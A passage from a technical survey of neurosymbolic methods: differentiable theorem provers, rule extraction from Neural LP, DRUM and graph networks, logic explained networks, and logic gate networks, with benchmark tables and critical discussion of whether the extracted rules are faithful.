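0.63  locatedIn(X,Y) ← neighborOf(X,Z), locatedIn(Z,Y)
0.32  locatedIn(X,Y) ← neighborOf(X,Z), neighborOf(Z,W), locatedIn(W,Y)
```

The second rule is useful but not always true. Egypt borders Israel, so the rule would place Egypt in Asia as well as Africa. A proof that uses the third rule can't score above 0.32, but this may be enough to rank the right region first if the other regions score lower. The experimenters had also supplied the shapes of these rules, and they added the shape with three body atoms only for S3, where the intended solution needs it.

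Scores on Countries are areas under the precision-recall curve, where 100 is perfect. The plain prover scored 90.8 on S1, 87.4 on S2 and 56.7 on S3, while ComplEx scored 99.4, 88.0 and 48.4. The prover beat ComplEx only on S3, where the prover's results varied widely between runs.

The other three knowledge bases were Kinship (relations in an Aboriginal Australian community), Nations (relations between 14 countries) and UMLS (biomedical concepts). For these, the system ranked each true test fact against altered versions of it. The rankings were scored by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is the average of 1 divided by the true fact's position. A perfect score is 1.

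| Knowledge base | ComplEx | Plain prover | Prover with auxiliary loss | Plain prover, corrected in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinship | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Nations | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| UMLS | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

The plain prover was mostly no better than ComplEx. All vectors start at random, and each example adjusts only the vectors used in the best proof, so the system is slow to learn which symbols are similar. Rocktäschel and Riedel therefore trained ComplEx jointly on the same vectors, as an auxiliary loss, and used only the prover at test time. This version beat ComplEx significantly on all three Countries tasks and also did better on UMLS. The rules evidently helped on these tasks, since ComplEx has the same kind of vectors without them.

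The 2017 paper reports that this version outperformed ComplEx on three of the four knowledge bases, but the result on Nations is doubtful. There, it had a slightly lower MRR than ComplEx and ranked the true fact first less often. It did better only at ranking the true fact in the top three.

The 2019 paper also reports, in a footnote, that faulty evaluation code inflated the 2017 results. The last column of the table gives the corrected scores. Minervini and colleagues did not recalculate the scores for ComplEx or the prover with the auxiliary loss, so the comparison on these three knowledge bases remains unsettled. The Countries figures for the plain prover did not change.

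### Making the search smaller

The original prover considers every proof up to its depth limit. If a rule has two body atoms and the knowledge base has 1,000 facts, the first atom matches all 1,000 facts to some degree, and for each of these the second atom again matches all 1,000. This one rule therefore produces a million proofs, of which at most one receives a gradient.

In 2018, Minervini and colleagues cut this number by keeping only the facts most similar to each goal. Similarity depends on distance, so fast approximate nearest-neighbour search can find these facts. This let them train on WordNet, with 38,696 entities and 112,581 training facts. The system classified 65.7 per cent of test facts correctly, compared with 68.3 per cent for an early embedding model.

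The 2019 Greedy Neural Theorem Prover also tries only the rules whose heads are closest to the goal. It can build each unknown predicate as a weighted mixture of named ones, which needs fewer parameters when there are few predicates. It accepts phrases from text as predicates too, representing each phrase by the average of its word vectors. One learned rule infers that X is located in Y from "X is a neighboring state to Z" and "Z is located in Y".

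The Greedy system's most informative result comes from FB122, a part of the Freebase knowledge base with 9,738 entities. The system was not given the 47 rules that earlier researchers had written for this dataset. On the 6,186 test facts that follow from those rules, it reached an MRR of 0.977, against 0.887 for ComplEx. On the other 5,057 test facts, it scored slightly lower than ComplEx, at 0.313 against 0.329. Learning rules therefore helped on the facts that followed from rules and made little difference on the rest. On WN18, a WordNet dataset, the two systems tied at 0.942. Many WN18 facts restate other facts in reverse, using pairs of relations such as has_part and part_of. On WN18RR, which removes most of these pairs, the Greedy system scored 0.434 and ComplEx 0.440.

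Conditional Theorem Provers, introduced in *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (Minervini, Riedel and colleagues, 2020), generate rules as they need them. A small trained network takes the vector of the goal's predicate and produces the vectors of a suitable rule. On Nations, the system generated two rules for each goal, while the original prover had to go through 60. Its MRR was 0.709, against 0.658 for the better of two Greedy versions, but on Kinship and UMLS the two systems scored almost the same.

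Conditional Theorem Provers were also tested on CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about family relations. They were trained on family graphs with two to four links and tested on graphs with up to ten. As the graphs grew, the accuracy of most ordinary neural networks fell quickly, while that of the Conditional prover fell much less. However, the prover received the relations as a labelled graph rather than as CLUTRR's written stories.

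Generated rules are harder to inspect because the network's weights no longer contain a list of them. To see the rules, a reader must give the network each predicate in turn and decode the output. Minervini and colleagues therefore also built a version that selects from a stored list of rules.

### Neural LP, DRUM and RNNLogic

Neural LP, which Fan Yang, Zhilin Yang and William Cohen introduced in 2017, learns rules without giving symbols similar vectors. It represents each predicate as a table of 0s and 1s, with a row and a column for every constant. The entry for *contact* in Alice's row and Bob's column is 1 if contact(alice, bob) is a fact. Multiplying two such tables as matrices gives the number of two-step paths between each pair of constants. Neural LP learns how much weight to give each predicate at each step, and how much to give paths of different lengths. A rule's confidence is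 the product of the weights along its path. Neural LP can learn only chain rules, in which each body atom starts where the previous one ended.

DRUM (2019) adds together several models of this type and can also follow predicates backwards. Its designers found that Neural LP gave high confidence to incorrect rules, according to *Neurosymbolic AI for Reasoning on Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (2023). In RNNLogic (2021), a recurrent network proposes rules, a second component scores them, and the network trains on the best ones before proposing more. *Neurosymbolic AI for Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (2023) notes that Neural LP and DRUM train only on true facts. This raises the risk of false predictions, which could be costly if a company used the rules to choose which drugs to test.

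Rocktäschel and Riedel acknowledged that Neural LP scaled better than the original theorem prover. The later provers beat Neural LP on Kinship and UMLS, but on WN18RR Neural LP scored 0.463, higher than the Greedy prover and ComplEx.

### Whether the extracted rules match the model

Yang and colleagues extracted rules from Neural LP by keeping every rule whose confidence exceeded a threshold. In *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*, Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik (2022) asked whether such rules make the same predictions as the model. They call extracted rules *sound* if the model predicts everything the rules derive, and *complete* if the rules derive everything the model predicts. (In ILP, "complete" refers to the positive examples instead.) Rules that are both sound and complete are *faithful*. These properties must hold for every possible set of facts, so they are much stricter than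 fidelity, which is an average over test inputs.

Tena Cucala and colleagues proved that no procedure can extract faithful rules from every Neural LP model, because the model counts paths and ordinary rules do not. Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models*, proved the same for DRUM and illustrate it with a medical example. Suppose a model gives weight 1 to the rule

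```
diagnose(X,Y) ← contact(X,Z), diagnose(Z,Y)
```

and predicts a diagnosis when the total exceeds 1.5. If Alice has been in contact with one flu patient, the total is 1 and the model predicts nothing. With two flu patients the total is 2, and the model predicts that Alice has flu. The rule as written gives the diagnosis after a single contact, so including it would be unsound. Leaving it out would make the rules incomplete. An exact rule has to require two different patients, which ordinary rules of this kind cannot express.

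The extracted rules are sound if the threshold for keeping a rule is at least as high as the threshold for predicting a fact. Tena Cucala and colleagues set the two thresholds equal and compared how many facts the rules and the model each produced on 12 benchmarks. On the benchmarks from Freebase and NELL, a knowledge base built from web pages, the rules often derived less than 3 per cent of the facts the model predicted. On those from WordNet, they typically derived between 5 and 30 per cent. Wang and colleagues found less than 7 per cent for DRUM.

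This happens mainly because the model adds up many small contributions. In a Neural LP model that allows three-step rules, a rule's confidence is the product of seven weights. If each weight is 0.5, the product is about 0.008. Few rules pass the threshold alone, but the sum of many weak rules can. The percentages show that a person who reads the extracted rules learns little about what the model will predict. They count every fact the model predicts, including wrong ones, so they don't show how many of its correct predictions are supported by a rule.

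Neural theorem provers avoid this problem because they take the best proof instead of adding proofs together. However, they suffer from loose matches, and their decoded rules aren't guaranteed to be complete. Tena Cucala and colleagues place them among the systems that offer no way to extract rules. This is too harsh for the 2017 paper, which gives a method for decoding rules.

To stop Neural LP from counting, Tena Cucala and colleagues replaced its sums with maxima, so that each prediction depends on a single best rule. The existing extraction procedure then gives faithful rules, and the modified model predicted about as well as the original.

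The same remedy can make DRUM's predictions much worse. Wang and colleagues measured the effect with the F1 score, which combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of true facts found. The version that uses only maxima lost less than 2 points on the Freebase benchmarks and gained nearly 4 on a dataset of family relations. But it lost between 6 and 14 points on the WordNet benchmarks, and its score fell from 85.4 to 31.9 on one NELL benchmark.

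Wang and colleagues also showed how to extract exact rules from an unmodified DRUM model by adding conditions such as "Z₁ and Z₂ are different". The number of combinations makes this impractical in general, but for a fixed set of facts, a second procedure finds sound rules that cover every prediction the model makes from them. This procedure took less than three minutes on each benchmark. The rules may not explain predictions the model makes when new facts are added.

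Faithful rules let a reader draw firm conclusions about the model. One of the top rules from the modified DRUM model on family relations was

```
sister(X,Y) ← daughter(X,Z), mother(Z,Y)
```

The rule does not require X and Y to be different people. Given the facts that Ann is Mary's daughter and Mary is Ann's mother, the rule implies that Ann is her own sister. Because the rules are faithful, the model makes this prediction too.

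### Knowledge-base completion in 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons still use the small datasets from 2017. When Sharifi and colleagues tested ANDRE, it reached 100 per cent accuracy on all versions of Countries, as did the earlier learner DFORL and the neural theorem prover with the auxiliary loss. Countries therefore no longer separates the better methods. On Nations, ANDRE had an MRR of 0.831, against 0.789 for DFORL and 0.565 for Neural LP. On UMLS, their MRRs were 0.772, 0.750 and 0.667 respectively.

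In the same table, the neural theorem prover scores 0.418 on Nations and 0.301 on UMLS, far below the 0.74 and 0.93 from 2017. The faulty evaluation may explain part of the gap, but ANDRE's tests also prepare and split the data differently, so the two sets of numbers are not comparable. The table includes no embedding model, so it doesn't show whether ANDRE would beat even ComplEx. Sharifi and colleagues add that their method may not make full use of the relations in large knowledge bases, because it first flattens them into a table. The evidence on larger datasets still comes from the older work, in which rule learners performed about as well as ComplEx or somewhat better.

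Other researchers have extracted sound rules from graph neural networks, which are widely used to complete knowledge bases. These networks give each constant a vector and update it repeatedly from the vectors of its neighbours. In *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) studied one of the most popular designs and developed methods for extracting sound rules and for proving that certain rules are not sound for a given network. They also changed the training to encourage sound rules, and found that networks with more sound rules tended to be less accurate.

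*Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (2025) examines networks that average over a constant's neighbours, and bans negative weights so that rules can be extracted. This restriction had little effect on accuracy on most datasets, but accuracy fell substantially on one designed so that extra facts can cancel a conclusion. The rules that explained individual predictions on LUBM, a dataset about universities, had 25 conditions on average, too many for most people to check at a glance.

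Some of the other extracted rules were short but absurd. On average, the networks had 2 sound rules with empty bodies on LUBM and 29 on a Freebase dataset. A rule with an empty body has no conditions, so its conclusion holds whatever the facts are. Because the rules are sound, the networks really do make these predictions for any input, which is a fault in the networks themselves.

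## Classifiers that state their own rules: logic explained networks

Many classification tasks use only a description of a single item, such as a patient or a bird, and involve no relations between objects. Logic explained networks are neural classifiers for these tasks. Their inputs are concepts that people have named, such as "has a yellow forehead", each with a value between 0 and 1. After training, a fixed procedure turns the network's behaviour into one logical formula per class.

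*Logic Explained Networks* (Ciravegna, Barbiero et al., 2021) describes the general design. *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna et al., 2021) develops a version that uses an entropy penalty to keep the formulas short. Both papers call the formulas first-order because each begins with "for every x". But the formulas contain only one variable and no relations, so in practice they are propositional.

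If the inputs are images, a separate network first estimates the concepts from the pixels. The formula covers only the step from concepts to class. It can show that a bird was classified as a yellow-headed blackbird because it has a yellow forehead and is mainly black, but not how the first network detected a yellow forehead.

### From weights to a formula

In the entropy-based version, each class has its own first layer. For one class, the procedure runs as follows.

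1. For each concept j, add up the absolute values of the weights that lead from it into the layer. Call the total γ_j.
2. Turn the totals into shares with a softmax: α_j = exp(γ_j/τ) / (sum of exp(γ_l/τ) over all concepts l). The designer chooses the temperature τ, and a low value concentrates the shares on a few concepts.
3. Divide every share by the largest one, so that the most relevant concept has a score of 1. Multiply each concept's value by its score before it enters the layer.
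4. During training, add a penalty to the loss, proportional to the entropy of the shares, −(sum of α_j log α_j). The entropy is 0 if one concept has the whole share, and highest if all shares are equal.
5. After training, drop every concept whose score is below 0.5. Round the remaining concept values and the network's output to 0 or 1.
6. List the rounded values for all the data in a table, one row per item. Barbiero and colleagues call this an empirical truth table because it may repeat some rows and lack others.
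7. For each row with output 1, join the concepts with AND, negating those that are 0. Join the resulting clauses with OR.

Suppose an item belongs to the class when exactly one of c1 and c2 is true, and c3 is irrelevant. After training, the totals for the three concepts are 3, 3 and 0.5. With a temperature of 1, the shares are 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04, and the scores are 1, 1 and 0.08. A value of 0.7 for c3 enters the layer as 0.06. The entropy is 0.83, compared with 1.10 for three equal shares. The penalty would be lowest with a single concept, but c1 alone doesn't determine whether exactly one of the two is true, so the ordinary loss keeps both.

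Five items might then look like this:

| Item | c1 | c2 | c3 | Output | Row in the truth table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.96 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.94 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1, 1 → 0 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0, 0 → 0 |

Items A and B both give "c1 and not c2", and C gives "c2 and not c1". With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the formula for the class is

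```
(c1 ∧ ¬c2) ∨ (c2 ∧ ¬c1)
```

If c3 had passed the threshold, the clause from C would also have required c3 to be true, because the data include no item with c2 true and the other two false. The formula would then have wrongly excluded such items. Dropping irrelevant concepts makes a formula more general as well as shorter.

A more common way to discourage unneeded inputs is to penalise the total size of the weights. Barbiero and colleagues compared this with the entropy penalty on a toy problem with four concepts. The weight penalty left an irrelevant concept with a score of about 0.99, while the entropy penalty pushed the scores of irrelevant concepts close to zero.

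### One case and a whole class

The clause from a single row explains one case, so the explanation for item C is "c2 and not c1". Such a clause lists every surviving concept, even those that aren't needed to classify that case. If the class were "c1 or c2", an item with both concepts true would get the explanation "c1 and c2", although either concept alone would be enough.

The formula for a class usually combines only some of these clauses. The procedure ranks the clauses by the number of items they cover and adds them one at a time as long as accuracy on validation data improves. This keeps outliers from lengthening the formula, but it also means that the explanation for an unusual patient can be missing from the formula for the class.

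### Four case studies

Barbiero and colleagues tested the method on four datasets:

- MIMIC-II holds records from intensive care. The network predicts from 90 concepts, such as "age high", whether a patient will recover.
- V-Dem rates 202 countries between 1789 and 2020. A first network predicts 82 indices, such as freedom of association, from 483 detailed indicators. A second uses the indices to decide whether a country is an electoral democracy.
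- MNIST consists of handwritten digits. The concepts are the ten digits, and the classes are "even" and "odd".
- CUB has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with concepts for colour, pattern and shape.

The table compares the network's accuracy, in per cent, with four alternatives. A Bayesian rule list is an ordered list of if-then rules, which an algorithm selects from frequent combinations of conditions. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. The rule-list figures come from Ciravegna and colleagues.

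| Dataset | Entropy network | Decision tree | Rule list | Ordinary network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II | 79.1 | 77.5 | 76.4 | 77.8 | 78.9 |
| V-Dem | 94.5 | 85.6 | 91.2 | 94.5 | 93.1 |
| MNIST | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| CUB | 93.0 | 81.6 | 90.8 | 93.1 | 91.9 |

The entropy network is almost as accurate as the black-box models. Its lead over the other readable models comes from V-Dem and CUB, since the differences on MIMIC-II are about as large as the margins of error. The comparison also somewhat favours the entropy network, because the researchers tuned its settings but left the rule lists on their defaults, and they limited the depth of the trees to keep their rules short.

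These figures describe the networks, so the next table gives four measures of the formulas themselves. The F1 score measures how well a formula picks out the right class when applied without the network. Length is the number of terms. Fidelity is 100 per cent by construction for trees and rule lists, which predict by applying their rules. Consistency measures how often the same concepts reappear when the method runs on different parts of the data.

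| Measure | Method | MIMIC-II | V-Dem | MNIST | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score (%) | Entropy network | 66.9 | 89.9 | 99.6 | 95.2 |
| | Decision tree | 69.2 | 85.5 | 99.7 | 89.4 |
| | Rule list | 70.6 | 91.2 | 99.8 | 96.0 |
| Length (terms) | Entropy network | 3.5 | 3.1 | 50.0 | 3.7 |
| | Decision tree | 66.6 | 30.2 | 47.5 | 45.9 |
| | Rule list | 57.7 | 145.7 | 1,352.3 | 8.9 |
| Fidelity (%) | Entropy network | 79.1 | 90.9 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
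| Consistency (%) | Entropy network | 28.8 | 46.3 | 100.0 | 35.5 |
| | Decision tree | 40.5 | 72.0 | 41.7 | 21.5 |
| | Rule list | 30.5 | 73.3 | 100.0 | 42.9 |

The network's advantage over rule lists disappears when a person uses the extracted formulas instead of the network, because the rule lists have higher F1 scores than the formulas on all four datasets. However, the entropy method's formulas are far shorter on three of the four datasets and score only a few points lower in F1. Training and extraction took less than three minutes on each dataset, while the rule lists took between seven minutes and three days.

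Consistency is a weak point, at 28.8 per cent on MIMIC-II. A hospital that retrained the network on a different sample of its patients could get a formula that mentions mostly different conditions. Barbiero and colleagues write that their method closely follows rule lists on this measure, but it is 27 percentage points behind them on V-Dem.

### Why a short formula can mislead

The two MIMIC-II formulas from one run are

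```
recover     ↔ ¬liver disease ∧ ¬stroke ∧ ¬malignancy
not recover ↔ malignancy ∨ (age high ∧ ¬first-day IV normal)
```

The double arrow means "if and only if", and "IV" refers to an intravenous measurement. Neither formula holds for a young patient with liver disease and no malignancy, and both hold for an old patient with none of the three diseases and an abnormal intravenous measurement. A reader would expect exactly one formula to hold for each patient, but this can fail because each class has its own layer, surviving concepts and truth table.

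The V-Dem formulas overlap too. A country is an electoral democracy if it has free elections, elected officials and an active civil society. It is a non-electoral one if it lacks any of these three, equal access to power, or an equal distribution of resources. A country with the first three but an unequal distribution of resources therefore satisfies both formulas.

The formulas also lose information that the network uses. A concept with a score of 0.49 disappears from the formula but still affects the prediction. The formula treats concept values of 0.51 and 0.99 as simply true, although the network distinguishes between them. These losses help explain why the formulas and the network disagree on about a fifth of the patients in MIMIC-II. In the background section's terms, the formulas are rules about a model, although the network's training makes them easier to extract. Barbiero and colleagues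 call the network "explainable by design" and very close to a white-box model, a description that fits the MNIST results much better than the clinical ones.

The fidelity of 99.9 per cent on CUB may also overstate how closely the formulas match the network. Each of the 200 species has its own formula, so if the researchers counted agreement separately for each one, a formula that was never true would still agree with the network on about 99.5 per cent of photographs. The F1 score of 95.2 is better evidence, because such a formula would score badly on it.

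The entropy network improves greatly on its predecessor, the ψ network, which restricts every unit to a few inputs, extracts a rule from each unit and merges the rules. The merged formulas agreed with the ψ network only 52 to 77 per cent of the time.

### Who supplies the concepts

In the bird study, each photograph came with labels for 312 attributes, and many of the labels were wrong. The researchers therefore treated an attribute as present in every photograph of a species if at least half of that species' photographs were labeled with it. They kept only the 108 attributes that were present in at least 10 species.

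As a result, every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, even if the bird's belly is out of sight. The logical task is then only to tell 200 fixed lists of labels apart, and a few conditions are enough for that. One formula identifies the rhinoceros auklet as a medium-sized bird with buff legs, which works within the dataset but does not define the species.

Later results suggest that cleaning the labels matters a great deal. In *LogicCBMs*, Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues (2025) trained a ψ network directly on a version of CUB's concept labels that describes individual photographs, and it reached 51 per cent accuracy. Ciravegna and colleagues used cleaned labels and reported 92 per cent for the same type of network, even though its inputs were concepts estimated from pixels. The experiments also differ in other ways, so the cleaning may not account for the whole gap.

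People shaped the concepts in the other datasets too. In MIMIC-II, someone chose the cut-off above which an age counts as "high". V-Dem's researchers compute its electoral democracy index from some of the 82 indices, including free elections and elected officials, so the formula for electoral democracy partly recovers a definition that V-Dem had already published.

Ciravegna and colleagues say the main limitation of their framework is that it needs symbolic inputs. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021) say the same in *PyTorch, Explain! A Python Library for Logic Explained Networks*, which describes the accompanying software. Both papers suggest that automatic concept discovery could reduce the labelling work. Even with good labels, a network can learn concepts that carry hidden information or mean something other than their names, as a later section explains.

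### Formula length as concepts multiply

If m concepts pass the threshold, the truth table has up to 2ᵐ different rows. The worst case is a class that depends on whether an odd number of the concepts are true. An OR of ANDs then needs 2ᵐ⁻¹ clauses of m terms each, and it cannot be shortened. That is 4 terms for two concepts, 80 for five, and 5,120 for ten.

The entropy penalty works by keeping m small, so it helps most when a few concepts really do determine the class. It didn't shorten the MNIST formulas, because all ten digits matter. The formula for "even" has five clauses, each of which lists all ten digits:

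```
(zero ∧ ¬one ∧ ¬two ∧ ¬three ∧ ... ∧ ¬nine) ∨ (two ∧ ¬zero ∧ ¬one ∧ ...) ∨ ...
```

Another type of logic explained network, the μ network, produced a version with five terms: not one, not three, not five, not seven and not nine. The two versions agree as long as each image shows exactly one digit. If the digit recogniser detects no digit, the short formula classifies the image as even and the long one does not. Ciravegna and colleagues present the short version as one of their best examples. The μ network's formulas for this task averaged 80.5 terms.

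On a harder task, shorter formulas can match the network less closely. For MIMIC-II, the μ network's formulas averaged 15.8 terms and agreed with the network on 88 per cent of patients, while the entropy network's averaged 3.5 terms and agreed on 79 per cent. However, formulas from a third type, the ReLU network, averaged 39.5 terms and agreed on only 76 per cent, so extra length doesn't guarantee a closer match.

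Barbiero and colleagues say a layperson can handle at most about nine terms, a figure based on psychological research into memory. Both papers measure readability by counting terms instead of testing readers. A count does not show whether a doctor would notice that the two recovery formulas conflict, or would make better decisions with them.

### Explaining graph networks

Some extensions learn the concepts instead of relying on people to label them. *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2022) introduces GLGExplainer, which explains graph neural networks after training. For each graph, an existing tool picks out the parts that most influenced the prediction. GLGExplainer clusters similar parts, and each cluster becomes a concept. A logic explained network then learns to reproduce the graph network's predictions from these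 concepts. Finally, a person looks at examples from each cluster and names it.

One test used 1,000 artificial graphs, each with up to three added shapes chosen from a house, a grid and a wheel. A graph belongs to class 1 if it contains exactly two of the shapes. The extracted formula was almost right, but it also put graphs with all three shapes in class 1. In doing so, it accurately described a fault in the graph network, which misclassified every training graph with all three shapes. Such graphs were rare and didn't occur in the test set, so test accuracy could not have revealed the fault.

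On 4,337 molecules, the formula for "mutagenic" reduced to the presence of a nitro group (NO₂), a well-known warning sign. The logic explained network matched the graph network's predictions on 96 per cent of the artificial graphs in the test set, 81 per cent of the molecules, and 85 per cent of a set of hospital contact networks. These figures measure agreement between the two networks, but the formula is itself an approximation of the logic explained network. To keep that approximation close, Azzolin and colleagues forced each part of a graph to belong to exactly one concept, which more than doubled the fidelity of the extracted formulas.

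Learned concepts can hide some of the logic. In the artificial graphs, one cluster was made up of parts that already contained two or more shapes. The formula treats this cluster as a single concept, so a reader has to look inside it to find the combination that matters.

### Deep Concept Reasoner and LogicCBMs

Deep Concept Reasoner (2023), from an overlapping group of researchers, uses a neural network to build a separate rule for each input. It makes its prediction by applying that rule to the concept values, whereas a logic explained network's formula approximates the prediction. Deep Concept Reasoner's rules use only AND, OR and NOT, so some are long. When Vemuri and colleagues trained it on a class that holds if an odd number of three concepts are true, it needed a chain of clauses.

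Their own system, LogicCBM, can express the same class as c1 ⊕ c2 ⊕ c3, where ⊕ means "exactly one of the two". It extends the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts from an image and then scores each class by a weighted sum of those concepts. LogicCBM inserts a layer of logic units between the two steps. Each unit takes two concepts and learns which of the 16 possible Boolean functions to apply, an idea from the logic gate networks in the next section. The score for each class is then a weighted sum of the units' outputs.

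The table gives accuracy in per cent on CUB, on AwA2 (50 kinds of animal) and on CIFAR100 (100 kinds of object).

| Model | CUB | AwA2 | CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain concept bottleneck | 75.2 | 88.8 | 55.4 |
| Bottleneck with an extra ordinary layer | 72.6 | 89.2 | 65.0 |
| Best of five other variants | 74.3 | 89.8 | 65.7 |
| LogicCBM | 81.1 | 90.0 | 68.5 |

The gain on CUB is large, and adding an extra ordinary layer did not produce it. On artificial images of cones, cubes and spheres, where the experimenters chose the rules, LogicCBM recovered all three rules in the comparison exactly and classified every image correctly. Deep Concept Reasoner misclassified 0.4 to 1.7 per cent of the images.

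On real photographs, the learned logic is harder to interpret. Vemuri and colleagues found that random pairs of concepts worked as well as learned pairs, so they used random ones. On CUB, 250 units cover 250 of the 48,516 possible pairs, so which pairs appear in an explanation depends partly on chance. One highlighted example for the ringed kingfisher is "a spotted wing pattern implies black upper parts". Any bird without spotted wings satisfies this condition, so it narrows down the species less than it seems to.

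LogicCBM also gives no single formula for a real class. A reader would have to add up 250 weighted conditions to reproduce a prediction for one bird species. The few conditions with the largest weights show what matters most, but Vemuri and colleagues don't report how often these alone would give the right class.

Their comparison with the ψ network raises a further doubt. LogicCBM reached only 64 per cent on CUB when they trained it directly on the true concept labels, compared with 81 per cent from photographs. Estimated concepts may be more useful because they smooth out labelling mistakes, or because they carry information about the species that isn't in the concept names.

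Named concepts let a person correct the model. Vemuri and colleagues took photographs that a model had misclassified and replaced the most misleading concept or logic unit with its true value. When this fixed the prediction, confidence in the correct species (on a scale from 0 to 1) rose by an average of 0.52 for LogicCBM and 0.21 for the plain model. The plain model received two corrections for each one in LogicCBM, since a logic unit combines two concepts.

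Conditions on more than two concepts need additional layers of logic units. Accuracy on CUB fell from 81.6 per cent with one layer to 77.6 with two and 58.8 with three. The deeper versions also had fewer units per layer, 60 instead of 250 in the three-layer model, so depth may not be the only cause.

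## Networks made of logic gates: training and performance

The logic units in LogicCBM come from differentiable logic gate networks, in which every unit learns to be a logic gate, such as AND or OR. After training, the network becomes an ordinary digital circuit. Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues introduced the method in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2022) as a way to make classifiers run faster.

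### One unit during and after training

The circuit takes bits as input, so the first step compares each pixel with one or more thresholds. With thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, a brightness of 0.6 becomes the bits 1, 1, 0. Each unit in the first layer reads two of these bits, and each unit in a later layer reads the outputs of two units in the layer before. These connections are random and stay fixed during training.

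Training determines which function each unit applies to its two bits. Two bits have four possible combinations, and a function outputs 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible functions. Each has a relaxed formula. The table gives one example from each of the five groups, with its value at a = 0.9 and b = 0.8.

| Group | Functions in it | Example | Relaxed formula | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
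| Constant | 2 | always 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass-through | 4 | a | a | 0.9 |
| AND type | 4 | a AND b | ab | 0.72 |
| OR type | 4 | a OR b | a + b − ab | 0.98 |
| XOR type | 2 | a XOR b | a + b − 2ab | 0.26 |

Each formula gives the probability that a gate outputs 1, where a and b are the probabilities that its two independent inputs are 1. XOR outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. The other functions follow by swapping inputs or negating, so "not both" is 1 − ab, or 0.28 when ab = 0.72.

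Each unit has 16 trainable scores, which a softmax turns into shares. During training, the unit outputs the average of all 16 formulas, weighted by these shares. For example, with inputs of 0.9 and 0.8, a unit that is 70 per cent AND and 30 per cent XOR outputs 0.7 × 0.72 + 0.3 × 0.26 = 0.582.

After training, each unit keeps only its top-scoring gate, which here is AND. If both inputs are 1, the mixture gives 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, while the AND gate gives 1. If only one input is 1, the mixture gives 0.3 and the AND gate gives 0. Later layers were trained on 0.7 and 0.3 but now receive 1 and 0. Together, many such differences produce the discretisation gap. A unit with nearly all its weight on one gate adds almost nothing to the gap.

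The last layer contains many units for each class. With 1,000 units and ten classes, each class has a group of 100. A class's score is the number of 1s in its group, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. During training, the score is the sum of the soft outputs divided by a temperature, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If one class's sum is ten higher than another's, a temperature of 10 makes that class about 2.7 times as probable, and a temperature of 1 about 22,000 times.

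### The first results

Petersen and colleagues tested their circuits on MNIST's handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. The circuit accuracies in the table were measured after discretisation, and the times are for one image on a single processor thread.

| Data | Network | Accuracy (%) | Storage | Time (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
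| MNIST | 48,000 gates | 97.69 | 23 KB | 0.6 |
| MNIST | 384,000 gates | 98.47 | 188 KB | 7 |
| MNIST | Ordinary network | 98.40 | 86 MB | 2,200 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512,000 gates | 57.39 | 250 KB | 7.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.12 million gates | 62.14 | 2.4 MB | 73 (estimate) |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary network, coarse colours | 50.79 | 48 MB | 1,200 |
| CIFAR-10 | Best ordinary network, full colours | 74.3 | 121 MB | 2,900 |

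The smallest MNIST circuit can classify about 1.6 million images a second on one processor core. A processor works on 64 bits at a time, so a single instruction can apply the same gate to 64 images. The circuits also need little storage, because four bits are enough to record which of 16 functions a unit uses, and a program can regenerate the random wiring from one stored number.

On MNIST, the discretisation gap was below 0.1 percentage points, and the circuit was as accurate as a far larger ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, which was harder, the 512,000-gate circuit beat an ordinary network given the same four levels of each colour. The largest circuit received 32 levels but was still 12 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary network without convolution, which received the full colours and used some extra training techniques.

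Training was slow because every unit had to evaluate its relaxed formulas at each step. The network with 5 million gates took 90 hours to train on a powerful graphics card.

### Convolution

Random wiring ignores where pixels lie in an image. Ordinary convolutional networks solve this by sliding small pattern detectors, called kernels, across the image and using the same weights at every position. *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2024) builds kernels out of gates. In a kernel of depth two, two gates each take a pair of bits from a small window, and a third gate combines their outputs. The CIFAR-10 networks use depth three, which takes eight bits and seven gates. The choice of bits is still random and fixed, but training determines which operation each gate performs, and the gates stay the same as the kernel moves across the image.

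Between stages, the network shrinks the image by replacing each two-by-two block of bits with one bit, which is 1 if any of the four is 1. Without this step, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0 to 81.5 per cent in a version with 28.9 million gates.

The next table compares the convolutional circuits with the best circuit from 2022 and two binary neural networks. A binary neural network is an ordinary network whose weights can take only two values, usually −1 and +1, so that it can run on simple hardware.

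| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Gates (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest circuit from 2022 | 62.14 | 5.12 |
| Convolutional, medium | 71.01 | 3.08 |
| Convolutional, base | 80.17 | 16.0 |
| Convolutional, largest | 86.29 | 61.0 |
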